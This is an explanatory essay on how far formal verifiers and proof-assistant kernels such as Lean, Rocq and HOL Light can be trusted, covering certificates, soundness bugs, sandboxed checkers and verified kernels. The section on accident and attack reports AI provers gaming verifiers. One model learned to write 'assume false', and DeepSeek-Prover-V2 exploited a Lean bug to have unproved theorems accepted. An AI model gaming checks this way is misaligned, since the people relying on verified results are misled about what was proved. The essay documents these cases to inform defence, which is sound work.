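# Who checks the checker: trust in formal verifiers and the limits of verifying them

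## What a verifier's verdict rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program or hardware design does what an exact description requires. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, a proof covers every input. Engineers have applied the method to compilers and operating systems, and mathematicians use the same verification software to check whether long arguments hold. The proofs quickly become too long for people to read. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, puts the first correctness proofs for the core of one operating system at around 20 person-years. By 2014, the specifications and proofs for that core ran to 480,000 lines.

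So a program called a *verifier* does the reading, and it accepts or rejects a claim about another program, a design or a theorem. AI systems now write many of the proofs that verifiers check, and they also find faults in the verifiers.

### Specifications and proofs

A *specification* is the formal statement of what somebody wants to prove. For a sorting program, it might require that the output values never decrease and that they are the same values that went in. Without the second requirement, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list would meet the specification.

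Ringer and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, a program that decides whether a string of characters matches a pattern. The pattern a\*b stands for any number of a's followed by one b, so "aaab" matches it and "ba" does not. The specification is a short list of rules: a character matches itself, a string that matches either of two patterns matches the pattern "one or the other", and so on. The program instead reads the string one character at a time, and the proof shows that it agrees with the rules on every pattern and every string. The proof cannot show that the rules capture what people mean by matching. For that, Ringer and colleagues rely on trying examples and comparing their rules with an existing formal theory.

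Programs of this kind usually come from a *proof assistant*, a system in which people or AI systems write proofs that a machine checks. The relevant ones here are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) assigns the first question to the verifier and the second to a human.

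A formal proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows a fixed rule that a machine can apply without judgement. HOL Light has ten such rules, one of which derives s = u from s = t and t = u. Users rarely write steps this small themselves and instead use search procedures or an AI model to generate them. These tools can be large and unreliable because a separate part of the proof assistant, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects the resulting proof.

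*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) describes two ways to arrange this. In systems descended from Edinburgh LCF, only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem". Other systems write out the finished proof in enough detail for a much simpler program to check. This record is called a *certificate*, and the simple program is a *checker*, which accepts or rejects certificates but does not search for proofs.

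### Why checking is easier than finding

Some claims can be proved by giving an example that others can check. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap operations that puts any input of a given length in order. One can prove that 35 comparisons are enough for 11 values by producing a network that sorts them with 35. By a classic theorem, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every input, so checking this network takes only 2,048 trial inputs.

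No single example can show that 34 comparisons are never enough, because the claim covers every possible network. Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, established it with a heavily optimised computer search, then had the search produce a certificate for the lower bound. A checker that Harder had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL accepted the certificate. After that, nobody needed to trust the search program, because if a bug had produced a bad certificate, a correct checker would have rejected it.

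The same asymmetry appears in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem that most automated verifiers rely on. The input is a set of *clauses*, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true at once. If a SAT solver, a program that answers such questions, reports "satisfiable", it can supply the assignment, and anyone can check it by substituting the values. In security work, people usually want the answer "unsatisfiable", because it means that no attack exists or no input breaks the policy. But as Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, that answer leaves nothing to inspect. Checking every assignment by hand or by computer is impractical, since with 300 variables the number of assignments has 91 digits.

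### One certificate, checked by hand

Philipp gives an example small enough to do on paper. There are two variables, x and y, and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice satisfies all four clauses, because there are only four possible choices and each clause rules out a different one. A certificate has to establish the same conclusion without going through the choices. In the LRAT format, it does this by adding clauses, each of which follows from the earlier ones, until it adds the *empty clause*. A clause is true when at least one of its parts is true. The empty clause has no parts, so it can never be true, and any set of clauses that implies it is unsatisfiable.

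The certificate has two steps, each with a hint that lists, in order, the clauses the checker must look at. Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4.

To test a new clause, the checker assumes the clause is false and then reads the hinted clauses. In each one except the last, all parts but one must already be false, and the checker records the remaining part as true. Every part of the last clause must already be false. That is a contradiction, so the assumption was wrong and the new clause follows.

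| Step | Clause read | Already recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1: x or y | x false (supposed) | y must be true |
| 5 | 2: x or not y | x false, y true | clause is false, so "x" becomes clause 5 |
| 6 | 5: x | nothing | x must be true |
| 6 | 3: not x or y | x true | y must be true |
| 6 | 4: not x or not y | x true, y true | clause is false, so the empty clause follows |

The empty clause is already false, so the checker has nothing to suppose and starts step 6 with nothing recorded. When the empty clause passes, the checker reports that the four clauses are unsatisfiable.

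Suppose the hint in step 6 had been 3, 5, 4. The checker would read clause 3 first, with nothing yet known about x or y, find two open parts where it needs one, and reject. The empty clause still follows, and a cleverer program could find the right order. An older format, DRAT, has no hints, so the checker has to do that work. LRAT keeps the checker simple by leaving the work to whoever writes the certificate. The full LRAT format also has deletions and a further kind of step, which this example does not need. A simple checker can still be slow, because certificates can be very large. The largest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes.

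### What a wrong verdict costs

A verifier can have a *soundness bug*, which makes it accept something false, or a *completeness bug*, which makes it reject something true. For example, a checker that rejected the correct certificate above because it mishandled clause numbers higher than four would have a completeness bug. The user would lose a result and probably notice. Philipp openly accepts this loss, noting that rejecting a correct certificate reduces coverage but never soundness. Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, though, since a checker that rejects everything is sound.

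Soundness bugs are harder to notice, because the user sees the verdict they hoped for. Philipp found one in lrat-check, a widely used checker for the format just described. The clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" can both be satisfied by making y true, yet lrat-check accepted a refutation of them whose only step was the empty clause, with no hints. That step must fail under the procedure above, because the checker never arrives at a false clause.

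In a proof assistant, a single such error can make every statement provable. HOL Light defines False as "every statement p is true", so anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of False can replace p with any statement, by an ordinary and correct rule, and obtain a proof of it. Other systems define False differently, but the result is the same. If P and its negation are both theorems, then "P or Q" follows from P for any Q, and Q follows from that and the negation of P.

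This happened in public in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026), a repository appeared with a disproof in Lean. Both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. Extracts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) recount that Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. The argument had nothing to do with Collatz, and the same bug could equally have been used to prove the conjecture.

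Harrison reports that early versions of HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light, had errors of this kind both in the logic itself, where the rules on paper permitted a bad definition, and in the code that carried out good rules. The coding errors mostly concerned the renaming of variables. Suppose a function ignores its input x and returns a different variable, also named x but of a different type. If a substitution makes the two types equal and the program fails to rename one of the variables, the function now returns its input. A true statement about the old function then becomes a false statement about the new one, from which False can be proved in a few steps.

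### The regress

Harrison's paper put the obvious question: who checks the checker? Spelled out, the worry goes as follows.

1. A verdict is worth no more than the verifier that gives it. If a verifier can accept false claims, its acceptance does not establish that a claim is true.
2. The verifier is a program.
3. Programs have bugs, and in a verifier some of those bugs may be soundness bugs.
4. A second verifier could check the first, but it is also a program, so the same three points apply to it, and to a third.
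5. Therefore no chain of verifiers, however long, ends in a verdict that rests on nothing unverified.

The argument is valid, but it concerns certainty and does not address how likely an error is. Its third premise generalises from experience and may not hold for a program of a few hundred lines. Harrison notes that many practitioners consider the worry somewhat pointless, because mainstream proof checkers have turned out far more reliable than proofs by hand. But Harrison also recalls at least one announcement that a prover had solved an open problem, when the result was due to a bug in the prover.

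A more practical way to put the regress is to ask what must be right for a given verdict to be right. This is the *trusted base*, and it usually includes more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean displaying its usual marks of approval beside a tiny, senseless proof of that theorem. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, outside the kernel. Even the strictest procedure that Lean's manual describes still relies on the logic, the kernel, the tool that runs the comparison, the sandbox around it, and the theorem having been stated without human error. Harrison concedes that there is no fully satisfactory answer to someone who also doubts the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

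People who build these systems have given four answers to the regress. The first is to keep the checker small enough to inspect. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives this as the reason for isolating Lean's kernel from the rest of the system. The second is to prove the checker correct. Carneiro (2024) aims to do this in *Lean4Lean*, a checker for Lean written in a language that permits proofs about the checker's own code. The third is to run several independent checkers because, according to a talk from Lean (2026), disagreement between them exposes bugs that a single checker would miss. The fourth is to watch the running system with a *runtime monitor*, a program that intervenes when a stated condition is about to fail and can hand over to a simple *fallback controller*.

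### Accident and attack

How much a soundness bug matters depends heavily on how someone would encounter it. An engineer trying to prove a theorem they believe is true will encounter a bug only if an honest proof happens to use the faulty code. For that engineer, years of use without a false theorem are good evidence that the next proof is also safe. Harrison argued similarly in 2006 that a bug nobody had seen in any other domain was unlikely to appear in one particular proof.

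That reasoning fails once somebody is looking for the bug. A search for any input that the verifier will accept leads straight to inputs that honest users never try, and a long clean record among honest users is little evidence about those. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if the goal is a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if the code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. For honest work, the manual considers the ordinary marks in the editor sufficient. For the malicious case, it recommends writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment, building the submitted proof in a sandbox, and replaying the exported proof through the kernel. That procedure also failed to catch the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, according to the release note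 for the repair, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

Unreviewed AI proofs belong in the malicious class, even though a model need not intend any deception, because a model rewarded when the verifier accepts will learn whatever produces acceptance. Philipp cites a research system whose model learned to write "assume false", which makes the verifier take a contradiction for granted and then accept everything. A filter can catch that trick by looking for the instruction, but a proof that exploits a kernel flaw need not contain any such phrase. Jason Rute raised roughly this concern in an October 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), where he feared subtle hacks in long proofs by models trained with reinforcement learning.

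By the following summer, Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported it, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). After the Collatz episode, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expected more such cases: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Philipp, who let AI agents write an entire set of checkers, could not tell from the results which of the agents' faults were honest errors and which were gaming. The design therefore treats every agent as an adversary rewarded for passing.

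## Trusting one small checker

The regress ends if somebody can establish that a verifier is correct without running another verifier. People have long done this for short programs by reading them. One person can read a few hundred lines of plain code several times, and strangers with no stake in the outcome can do the same. It then doesn't matter whether a proof came from a careless student or a hostile AI model, because the same few hundred lines check it. In slides for the ITP School (2023), John Harrison argued that a prover becomes dramatically more reliable when its correctness depends only on a small amount of code.

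### Keeping the critical code in one place

A system meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it can produce certificates that a much simpler program can check. Henk Barendregt named the criterion after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. SAT solvers meet it with LRAT certificates, and Lean meets it because it can export a finished proof as text for a separate checker to read. One such checker, Chris Bailey's nanoda, is written in Rust and has under 5,000 lines.

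The LCF design gets a similar effect without writing anything out. In HOL Light, a theorem is a value with two parts, a set of assumptions and a conclusion. Code outside the kernel can store theorems and pass them around, but it has to call a kernel function to get a new one.

The function for transitivity, for example, takes two theorems. It checks that both conclusions are equations and that the right side of the first matches the left side of the second. It then returns an equation between the two outer sides, under the assumptions of both theorems. If a faulty search tool supplies "s = t" and "v = u", where t and v differ, the function raises an error. The user doesn't get a proof, but the fault does no other harm.

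Harrison observes that an LCF system meets the de Bruijn criterion in a loose sense, because the kernel checks each step of a proof as the system builds it, although the proof exists only for a moment. A programmer can easily make the kernel record those steps for another program to check.

HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines, and its logic adds three axioms and two principles of definition to the ten rules. Even a definition can make the logic inconsistent. Early versions of HOL allowed a constant's definition to involve a type variable that did not occur in the constant's own type. For example, define c as the statement "any two things of type A are equal", where A can stand for any type. Since c is simply true or false, its type doesn't record which A was meant. Then c is true if A has only one member, but false if A is the type of truth values, because true and false differ. Both results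 follow from the same definition, so true equals false, and everything is provable. The fix was to require that every type variable in the definition also occur in the constant's type.

A small kernel is reassuring because a reader can follow an argument like that one and then look for the condition in the code. The renaming errors in early HOL systems suggest also checking the kernel function that substitutes types into an expression. This function has to detect when two variables are about to collide, abandon the attempt, rename one of them and start again. It also saves time by reusing parts of the expression that have not changed. It is one of the most intricate functions in the kernel, so a reviewer with only an hour should probably use it to check this function.

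Making a checker simpler can also shift responsibility onto its users. The main operation of Metamath, which Norman Megill designed in 1990, is to substitute expressions for variables and check that certain variables stay distinct. It is so easy to implement that *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) reports 17 verifiers in almost as many programming languages. But Metamath treats a formula as a string of symbols, without working out its structure. If somebody adds a rule for "implies" and forgets the parentheses, "A implies B implies C" has two readings, and anyone who mixes them can prove a contradiction. No program can decide in general whether a set of grammar rules is ambiguous. Carneiro's system, Metamath Zero, avoids this problem by storing formulas as trees, but its verifier must include a parser.

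Short code also needs people to read it. One Metamath user found soundness bugs in a couple of the major verifiers and attributed them to how few people use the verifiers or study their code.

### Why the checker needs its own process

In the LCF design, the programming language enforces the barrier between the kernel and the rest of the program, so the barrier holds only if the language offers no way around it. In the 2018 mailing-list thread *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, a participant mentions known exploits of OCaml, HOL Light's host language, and a common response that users should take care not to use those exploits. That is reasonable advice to a colleague, but it does not stop an attacker.

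Carneiro generalizes the problem. A C++ program can perform an operation whose behavior the language standard leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. If that happens anywhere in the program, it may corrupt the kernel's memory. The kernel's correctness therefore depends on every line of the program, and counting only the kernel's lines understates how much code has to be correct.

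Carneiro's remedy is to run the verifier as a separate process, so that the operating system keeps other programs out of its memory. The verifier reads a proof file and a specification, which a person must also read and understand. It treats the proof file as potentially malicious, and no file should be able to make it misbehave or overwrite its own memory. This approach still requires some trust in the operating system, which can allow one process to tamper with another.

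Such a checker also has to be fast, or people will not run it. Metamath Zero checked a library of more than 34,000 proofs in about 195 milliseconds. The standard libraries of Isabelle, Coq and Lean took over an hour to compile, though Carneiro concedes that this comparison is unfair.

In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) demonstrated the danger in practice. Lean's kernel uses fast built-in routines for whole-number arithmetic. Hanson created a number malformed in memory in a way that ordinary safe Lean code cannot produce. The kernel gave contradictory answers when comparing it with another number, which let Hanson "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in only a few more lines.

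Two tools for rechecking finished proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof. SafeVerify loads Lean's compiled files directly into memory, which left the malformed number unchanged. Comparator, the main tool in the strict procedure in Lean's manual, rejected the proof. Before checking a proof, Comparator writes it out as text and reads that text back. This turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof no longer worked.

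Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, argued in the same discussion that numbers were not the real issue. A compiled file can contain references that point to the wrong parts of memory, and no kernel can guard against all of them. Böving described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user, and suspected that Rocq's kernel had the same weakness. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the project's list of serious bugs, supports that suspicion. It includes a fixed bug in which Coq did not properly check data from compiled files, and an unfixed one that a handcrafted file can exploit.

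Language models were already producing proofs that game Lean, without anyone asking for them, when Vlad Tsyrklevich asked Böving why anyone except AI companies should care whether somebody can game a Lean proof. The question is fair for people who check their own work. In May 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) described at least three accepted proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The model had learned to combine a search command, which leaves a placeholder where a proof should be, with a change of type that triggered a bug in Lean's front end. Lean 4.9.0 then failed to report the placeholder and never passed the theorem to the kernel.

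The kernel made no mistake, since it never received the proof. Rute notes that checking the theorem's axioms in Lean would have exposed the trick, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Running lean4checker alone would not have exposed it, because the faulty theorem was not in the file it checks. One benchmark had counted proofs that no kernel had checked, though Rute expected the correction to lower the model's score by less than a percentage point.

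Comparator guards against this kind of failure by requiring a proof of the theorem the user asked for. But the user has to run it correctly. Lean's *Comparator* warns against compiling the submitted proof beforehand, because compilation runs the submitter's code, which could alter the user's copy of the theorem. The recommended command also works around a vulnerability in landrun, its sandboxing program.

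Comparator follows Carneiro's design only in part, because it runs Lean's kernel inside its own process. Its developers reason that the input has already passed through text by this stage, so the worst that can still happen is that the kernel accepts an invalid proof, which a kernel in a separate process would accept too.

Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) give a rough idea of how much this separation helps. They list five definite soundness problems and report that three do not affect users of Comparator. The other two survive the conversion to text, including the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Separation protects the kernel from tampering, but it cannot correct a rule that the kernel applies wrongly.

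### The record among honest users

People who use provers for their own work have rarely found these bugs a serious problem. Schmalz (2012) asked on a mailing list for evidence that differences in soundness between provers mattered in practice. Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, replied, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs." But he had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms.

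Paulson's testimony draws on decades of experience, but he has a prover of his own to defend, and he cannot report bugs that nobody noticed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Machine Logic, he acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that a monstrous new one could appear the next day.

Paulson also defines a soundness bug more narrowly than some users might. In the 2018 thread, Paulson recalls the discovery that a devious enough Isabelle user could prove that 1 equals 0 by sneaking in an elaborate circular definition. Paulson did not count this as a soundness bug, because users should take responsibility for their definitions. By that standard, when a model wrote the proof, somebody still has to read every definition.

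According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. The bug list that accompanies Coq 8.20 covers about twenty years of stable releases, going back to 8.0. It contains 49 critical bugs that the developers have fixed, six that they have not, and one more that was probably harmless.

Nineteen of the 49 bugs concern the machinery that evaluates expressions and compares the results. Some are errors in arithmetic or memory handling. In one, Coq confused a data type's constructors, the basic ways of making its members, when there were more than 256. In another, translating names into OCaml could make True and False the same.

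For many of the bugs, the developers also rate how likely an honest user is to run into them. They describe one as "unprobable by chance" and say that another, a memory fault, is unlikely to cause anything worse than a crash without a deliberate attack. A few were more dangerous, including one that Enrico Tassi found by running coqchk, Coq's separate checker for compiled files, on a large mathematical library. Coq had failed to save some of the conditions that keep its logic consistent, and the developers warn that somebody could exploit the fault by mistake.

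The list shows that these bugs can last for years, but not how often a finished proof depended on one. An error in checking a certain kind of infinite object entered Coq before version 7.0 and stayed until April 2014, undetected through years of honest use.

### Why some kernels keep growing

In the title of his July post, Paulson asks why so much is in the kernel. In Isabelle and HOL Light, the tools that define data types and recursive functions work outside the kernel. They construct each new object from the existing logic and prove its properties through the ordinary rules. If such a tool contains a bug, the proof normally fails. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel itself accepts declarations of new data types, so it must decide whether each declaration is safe and produce the rules for reasoning about it. A mistake in that code can make the logic inconsistent. Paulson associates the larger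 kernels with systems that keep whole proofs as objects, and thinks building things outside the kernel is worth the extra work.

Defenders of Lean and Rocq make a substantial argument that the kernel needs to compute, because types in these systems can contain values. A list might have the type "list of length 4", and the kernel may need to accept a list of length 2 + 2 in its place, which requires calculating 2 + 2. Computation is therefore part of the logic, and it lets a proof run a procedure instead of recording each arithmetic step. Users also want functions that they can execute, whereas in a system that builds functions from sets, a definition may establish that every input has an output without giving a way to calculate it.

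The reply justifies some computation in the kernel, but not every kernel feature. For example, Rocq's kernel checks that recursive functions terminate. Lean has a similar logic but does most of that work in its front end, which translates recursive functions into simpler rules. Lean's users have also discussed moving its treatment of nested data types out of the kernel, so that the kernel would only check the result.

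Rocq's termination check shows the risk of keeping such a feature in the kernel. A function that never finishes can appear to return anything, including a proof of False, so Rocq must reject it. Rocq (2025) listed a fix for incorrect termination checking among the highlights of version 9.1. Less than a year later, VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* described a different failure. When several functions called one another, the kernel examined only calls from a function to itself. If there were none, it treated certain inputs as unchanging, even though they could grow as the functions called each other. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) recorded another termination bug, affecting versions up to 9.2.0, under the kind of public identifier that security researchers use for flaws in browsers and servers.

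Lean's kernel also grew. Carneiro noted in 2024 that the developers had extended it for performance with arithmetic on large numbers, nested data types and built-in projections, which extract one field from a structured value. Some soundness bugs were introduced in the process. All three features were involved in problems again in 2026. The arithmetic mishandled Hanson's malformed number, the false Collatz disproof used nested types, and a bug OpenAI reported later that summer involved projections.

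### What happens when somebody goes looking

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False in several proof assistants. The model received more expert guidance for some systems than for others, so the results can't be used to rank the systems by safety. Stérin also shares credit with Jonathan Brossard for finding the Rocq bug involving functions that call one another.

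That summer, people and models searching for faults found a series of them. Lean's developers issued five releases with kernel fixes between 22 July and 14 September. The first fixed the bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker can exploit the bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Such code can already get a false proof accepted in cruder ways, so the bug gave attackers nothing new, and it did not affect Comparator.

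Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) describe three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models. One was in the runtime, beneath the kernel. The other two were in the kernel, and one of them is a good test of how much reading can achieve.

To save time, the kernel kept a cache that grouped expressions it had found to be equal. Its equality test never gave a false "yes", but it sometimes missed a true equality. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. With the cache, the kernel correctly answered "yes" for A and C if it had already compared the other two pairs, but "no" if it had not. A crafted input used this inconsistency to make the kernel build a reasoning rule that disagreed with its own stated type, which led to a proof of False. A reviewer who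 read the equality test and the cache separately could easily have found nothing wrong with either.

The projection bug was simpler. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. It must therefore forbid extracting data from a proof, because two "equal" proofs could contain different numbers. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a proof, it treated it as if it were not one and allowed the extraction instead of rejecting the input. The much smaller checker nanoda accepted the same false proof.

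Several of these attacks bypassed Lean's front end and sent declarations directly to the kernel. According to extracts from Leo de Moura's postmortem at skybrian, the front end would have caught the bad input behind the Collatz disproof. Version 4.33.1 added another check to the kernel that the front end already performed, and Lean's release notes for that version (2026) encouraged all users of earlier versions to upgrade. The front end had therefore been part of the protection for honest users. Leaving such checks to other code can keep a kernel smaller, but it does not make the kernel safer, because an attacker can bypass that code.

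HOL Light's kernel has no nested data types, no termination check and almost no evaluation, so most of the faults above have no counterpart there. This simplicity is a better argument for a small kernel than the number of lines, since nanoda is also small but has to implement Lean's richer logic. Small size also helps after somebody finds a fault. Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after the report. But neither a simple logic nor a quick repair shows that the remaining code is correct, and even a patient reader can miss an error that appears only when two correct-looking pieces of code interact.

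## Proving a proof assistant correct, and what it cannot prove about itself

A proof about a kernel's code would cover every such interaction, just as a proof about a sorting program covers every list. In his 2006 slides, Harrison found it unsatisfactory that he and other prover developers "urge formality on others while developing provers so casually."

Harrison distinguished three levels at which a checker can fail. The logic may be inconsistent, somebody may have written down its rules wrongly, or the code may not follow the rules. A proof that covers all three takes four steps:

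1. Describe the logic inside a proof assistant, including what its statements mean.
2. Prove that each inference rule is *sound*, so that true premises always give a true conclusion.
3. Prove that the kernel's code follows those rules.
4. Translate the code with a compiler that somebody has proved correct, so that the result holds for the machine code that actually runs.

The most complete line of work is on higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL Light and the related provers HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL. Harrison covered the first two steps and part of the third. Ramana Kumar and colleagues went further, and their kernel became the core of Candle, a prover whose correctness proof extends to its machine code.

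### From the rules to the machine code

Harrison gave HOL's statements a meaning in terms of sets. Each type stands for a non-empty set, and each expression of that type stands for a member of the set. A theorem is true if its conclusion holds for all values of the variables that satisfy its assumptions. Most rules are then easy to prove sound. The transitivity rule, for example, is sound because if s and t stand for the same member, and t and u do too, then so do s and u.

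The rule that substitutes types into an expression was much harder to verify, because its code has to detect and repair clashes between variable names. Harrison proved that substituting a type for a type variable and then evaluating the expression gives the same meaning as evaluating the original expression with the type variable standing for that type. This statement doesn't mention renaming, so a reader can judge it without following the most intricate function in the kernel. If the function had confused two variables, the two meanings would have differed somewhere and the proof would have failed.

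For the third step, Harrison copied the OCaml functions into HOL by hand. Some copies match the original almost line for line. The copy of the type-substitution function differs more, because HOL functions cannot raise exceptions or test whether two expressions occupy the same place in memory. Harrison represented an exception as a special return value and left out the memory test, which only saves time.

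Two larger gaps remained. The model had a fixed set of types and constants, so it could not have exposed the early HOL bug in which a definition made true equal false. It also did little to guard against problems in OCaml, such as the mutable strings that Harrison knew left the kernel's types and expressions imperfectly protected. Harrison called the work a proof of concept, but it settled his main practical worry, renaming.

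In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added definitions. They attached to every theorem a record of the types and constants defined so far. A *model* of such a record interprets its types and constants so that all its axioms are true. They proved that if a record has a model, it still has one after a valid definition is added, so the definition cannot introduce a contradiction. The rule for new constants, which they proved sound in an earlier version of the work, *HOL with Definitions*, includes the condition on type variables that fixed the early HOL bug. The work also exposed several errors in a formal description of HOL's meaning written for another prover, ProofPower. Nobody had proved anything about that description before.

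They also produced a verified kernel of their own. They wrote each kernel function by hand in HOL4, following HOL Light's OCaml code closely, and proved that it returns only theorems that the rules allow. A tool then translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a mathematical definition of what every program does. For each function, the tool also produced a proof that the CakeML code computes the same result. Kumar and colleagues had generated new code from a model they had proved correct, rather than modelling the code people were running as Harrison had, so the OCaml version of HOL Light still had no such proof.

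*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes how a team built Candle, a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. HOL Light users enter new code while the prover is running, so the soundness proof has to cover code outside the kernel, including programs that nobody has written yet.

The team proved that, after every step of every permitted program, any value in memory that represents a type, an expression or a theorem is one that the kernel's rules allow. Candle checks new code before running it and rejects any that tries to build such a value directly or write to an output channel reserved for the kernel. Programs that pass this check can get new theorems only from the kernel. Other LCF systems rely on the programming language to enforce that restriction.

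The loop that reads, compiles and runs the user's input needed a much weaker proof. The team only had to show that the loop never reaches a state for which the language's definition gives no next step, not that it does what the user wants. The correctness proof of the CakeML compiler, which has its own trusted base, then extended the result to machine code.

The final theorem is about text on the reserved channel. It can't cover ordinary screen output, because a user can make the program print any string, including one that looks like a theorem. To benefit from the guarantee, the user has to call the kernel's own printer, which writes out each theorem along with the definitions in force. The result is hard to read but unambiguous. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that the printer's text goes to the program's ordinary output by default, where an imitation could appear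 beside it. To keep the printer's text separate, a user has to edit a C file and rebuild the system.

By 2022, Candle ran most of the scripts that HOL Light loads at startup. Its soundness proof makes adding features to the kernel less risky. In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025), Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues added a fast way to evaluate expressions and extended the proof to cover it. They then reproduced the code in HOL4's kernel with minor changes. HOL4 has no soundness proof of its own, so its users get a feature based on proved code inside an unproved program.

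### Why HOL can be used to study HOL

Harrison checked these proofs in HOL Light, and Kumar and colleagues checked theirs in HOL4, so both used HOL to reason about HOL. Two classic theorems seem to rule this out. They apply to any consistent theory T whose axioms a program can list and which has enough arithmetic to describe its own formulas and proofs. T ⊢ φ means that T has a proof of φ, and ⌜φ⌝ is the formula φ treated as text. Prov(⌜φ⌝) is the formula, in T's own language, for "T has a proof of φ".

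- Tarski's theorem: no formula True in T's language satisfies T ⊢ True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every φ. In plain words, T cannot define truth for its own sentences.
- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: T ⊬ Con(T), where Con(T) is ¬Prov(⌜False⌝). In plain words, T cannot prove that it is free of contradiction.

Tarski's theorem is based on the liar paradox. If T could define its own truth, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", making T inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a proof of Con(HOL) in plain HOL would therefore be cause for alarm, because it would mean that HOL is inconsistent.

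Harrison therefore proved two slightly different statements, a possibility that Rob Arthan had pointed out:

- HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞)
- HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)

The first proof uses ordinary HOL to show that a weaker system, HOL without its axiom of infinity, is consistent. The second shows that full HOL is consistent, using a stronger system with an extra axiom called I.

HOL starts with two basic types, the truth values and a type of unspecified individuals. According to the axiom of infinity, there are infinitely many individuals. Without that axiom, a model needs only one individual, and every type built from the two basic types can be finite. For example, there are two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those four functions to truth values. Full HOL has an infinite set that can represent all these finite types, so it can supply a model of HOL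 without the axiom.

With infinitely many individuals, there are more sets of individuals than individuals, more sets of those sets, and so on without end. HOL can describe each stage, but it cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all. Axiom I asserts that there is such a set. In symbols, there is a size ι such that

ℵ₀ < ι, and whenever κ < ι, also 2^κ < ι.

Here ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers, and 2^κ is the number of subsets of a set of size κ. The standard set theory ZF proves that such a size exists, so Harrison could reasonably say that nothing about the axiom was dubious.

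Gödel's theorem also applies to HOL + I, so a proof that HOL + I is consistent must rely on something that HOL + I cannot prove. ZF is strong enough for such a proof, but ZF then needs justification too. Carneiro's earlier consistency proof for Lean likewise assumes ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) together with *n* inaccessible cardinals for every number *n*. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove that they exist.

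This limit has less to do with everyday bugs than one might expect. A typical kernel bug is the code accepting something that the rules forbid, whereas a contradiction in HOL's axioms would be a startling discovery about mathematics. Harrison reports that renaming errors, almost all of the implementation bugs in HOL systems, produced contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. A proof that the code was correct for HOL without that axiom would therefore have exposed them.

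Kumar and colleagues make the distinction more precise. Proving a rule sound means showing that it preserves truth in every model, which doesn't require knowing that any model exists. Concluding from this that HOL is consistent does require a model. Gödel's theorem restricts only proofs of consistency. A mistake in a rule, such as the early one about definitions, is a failure of soundness, so HOL can be used to look for it. HOL can also be used to look for mistakes in code, such as Coq's mishandling of data types with more than 256 constructors.

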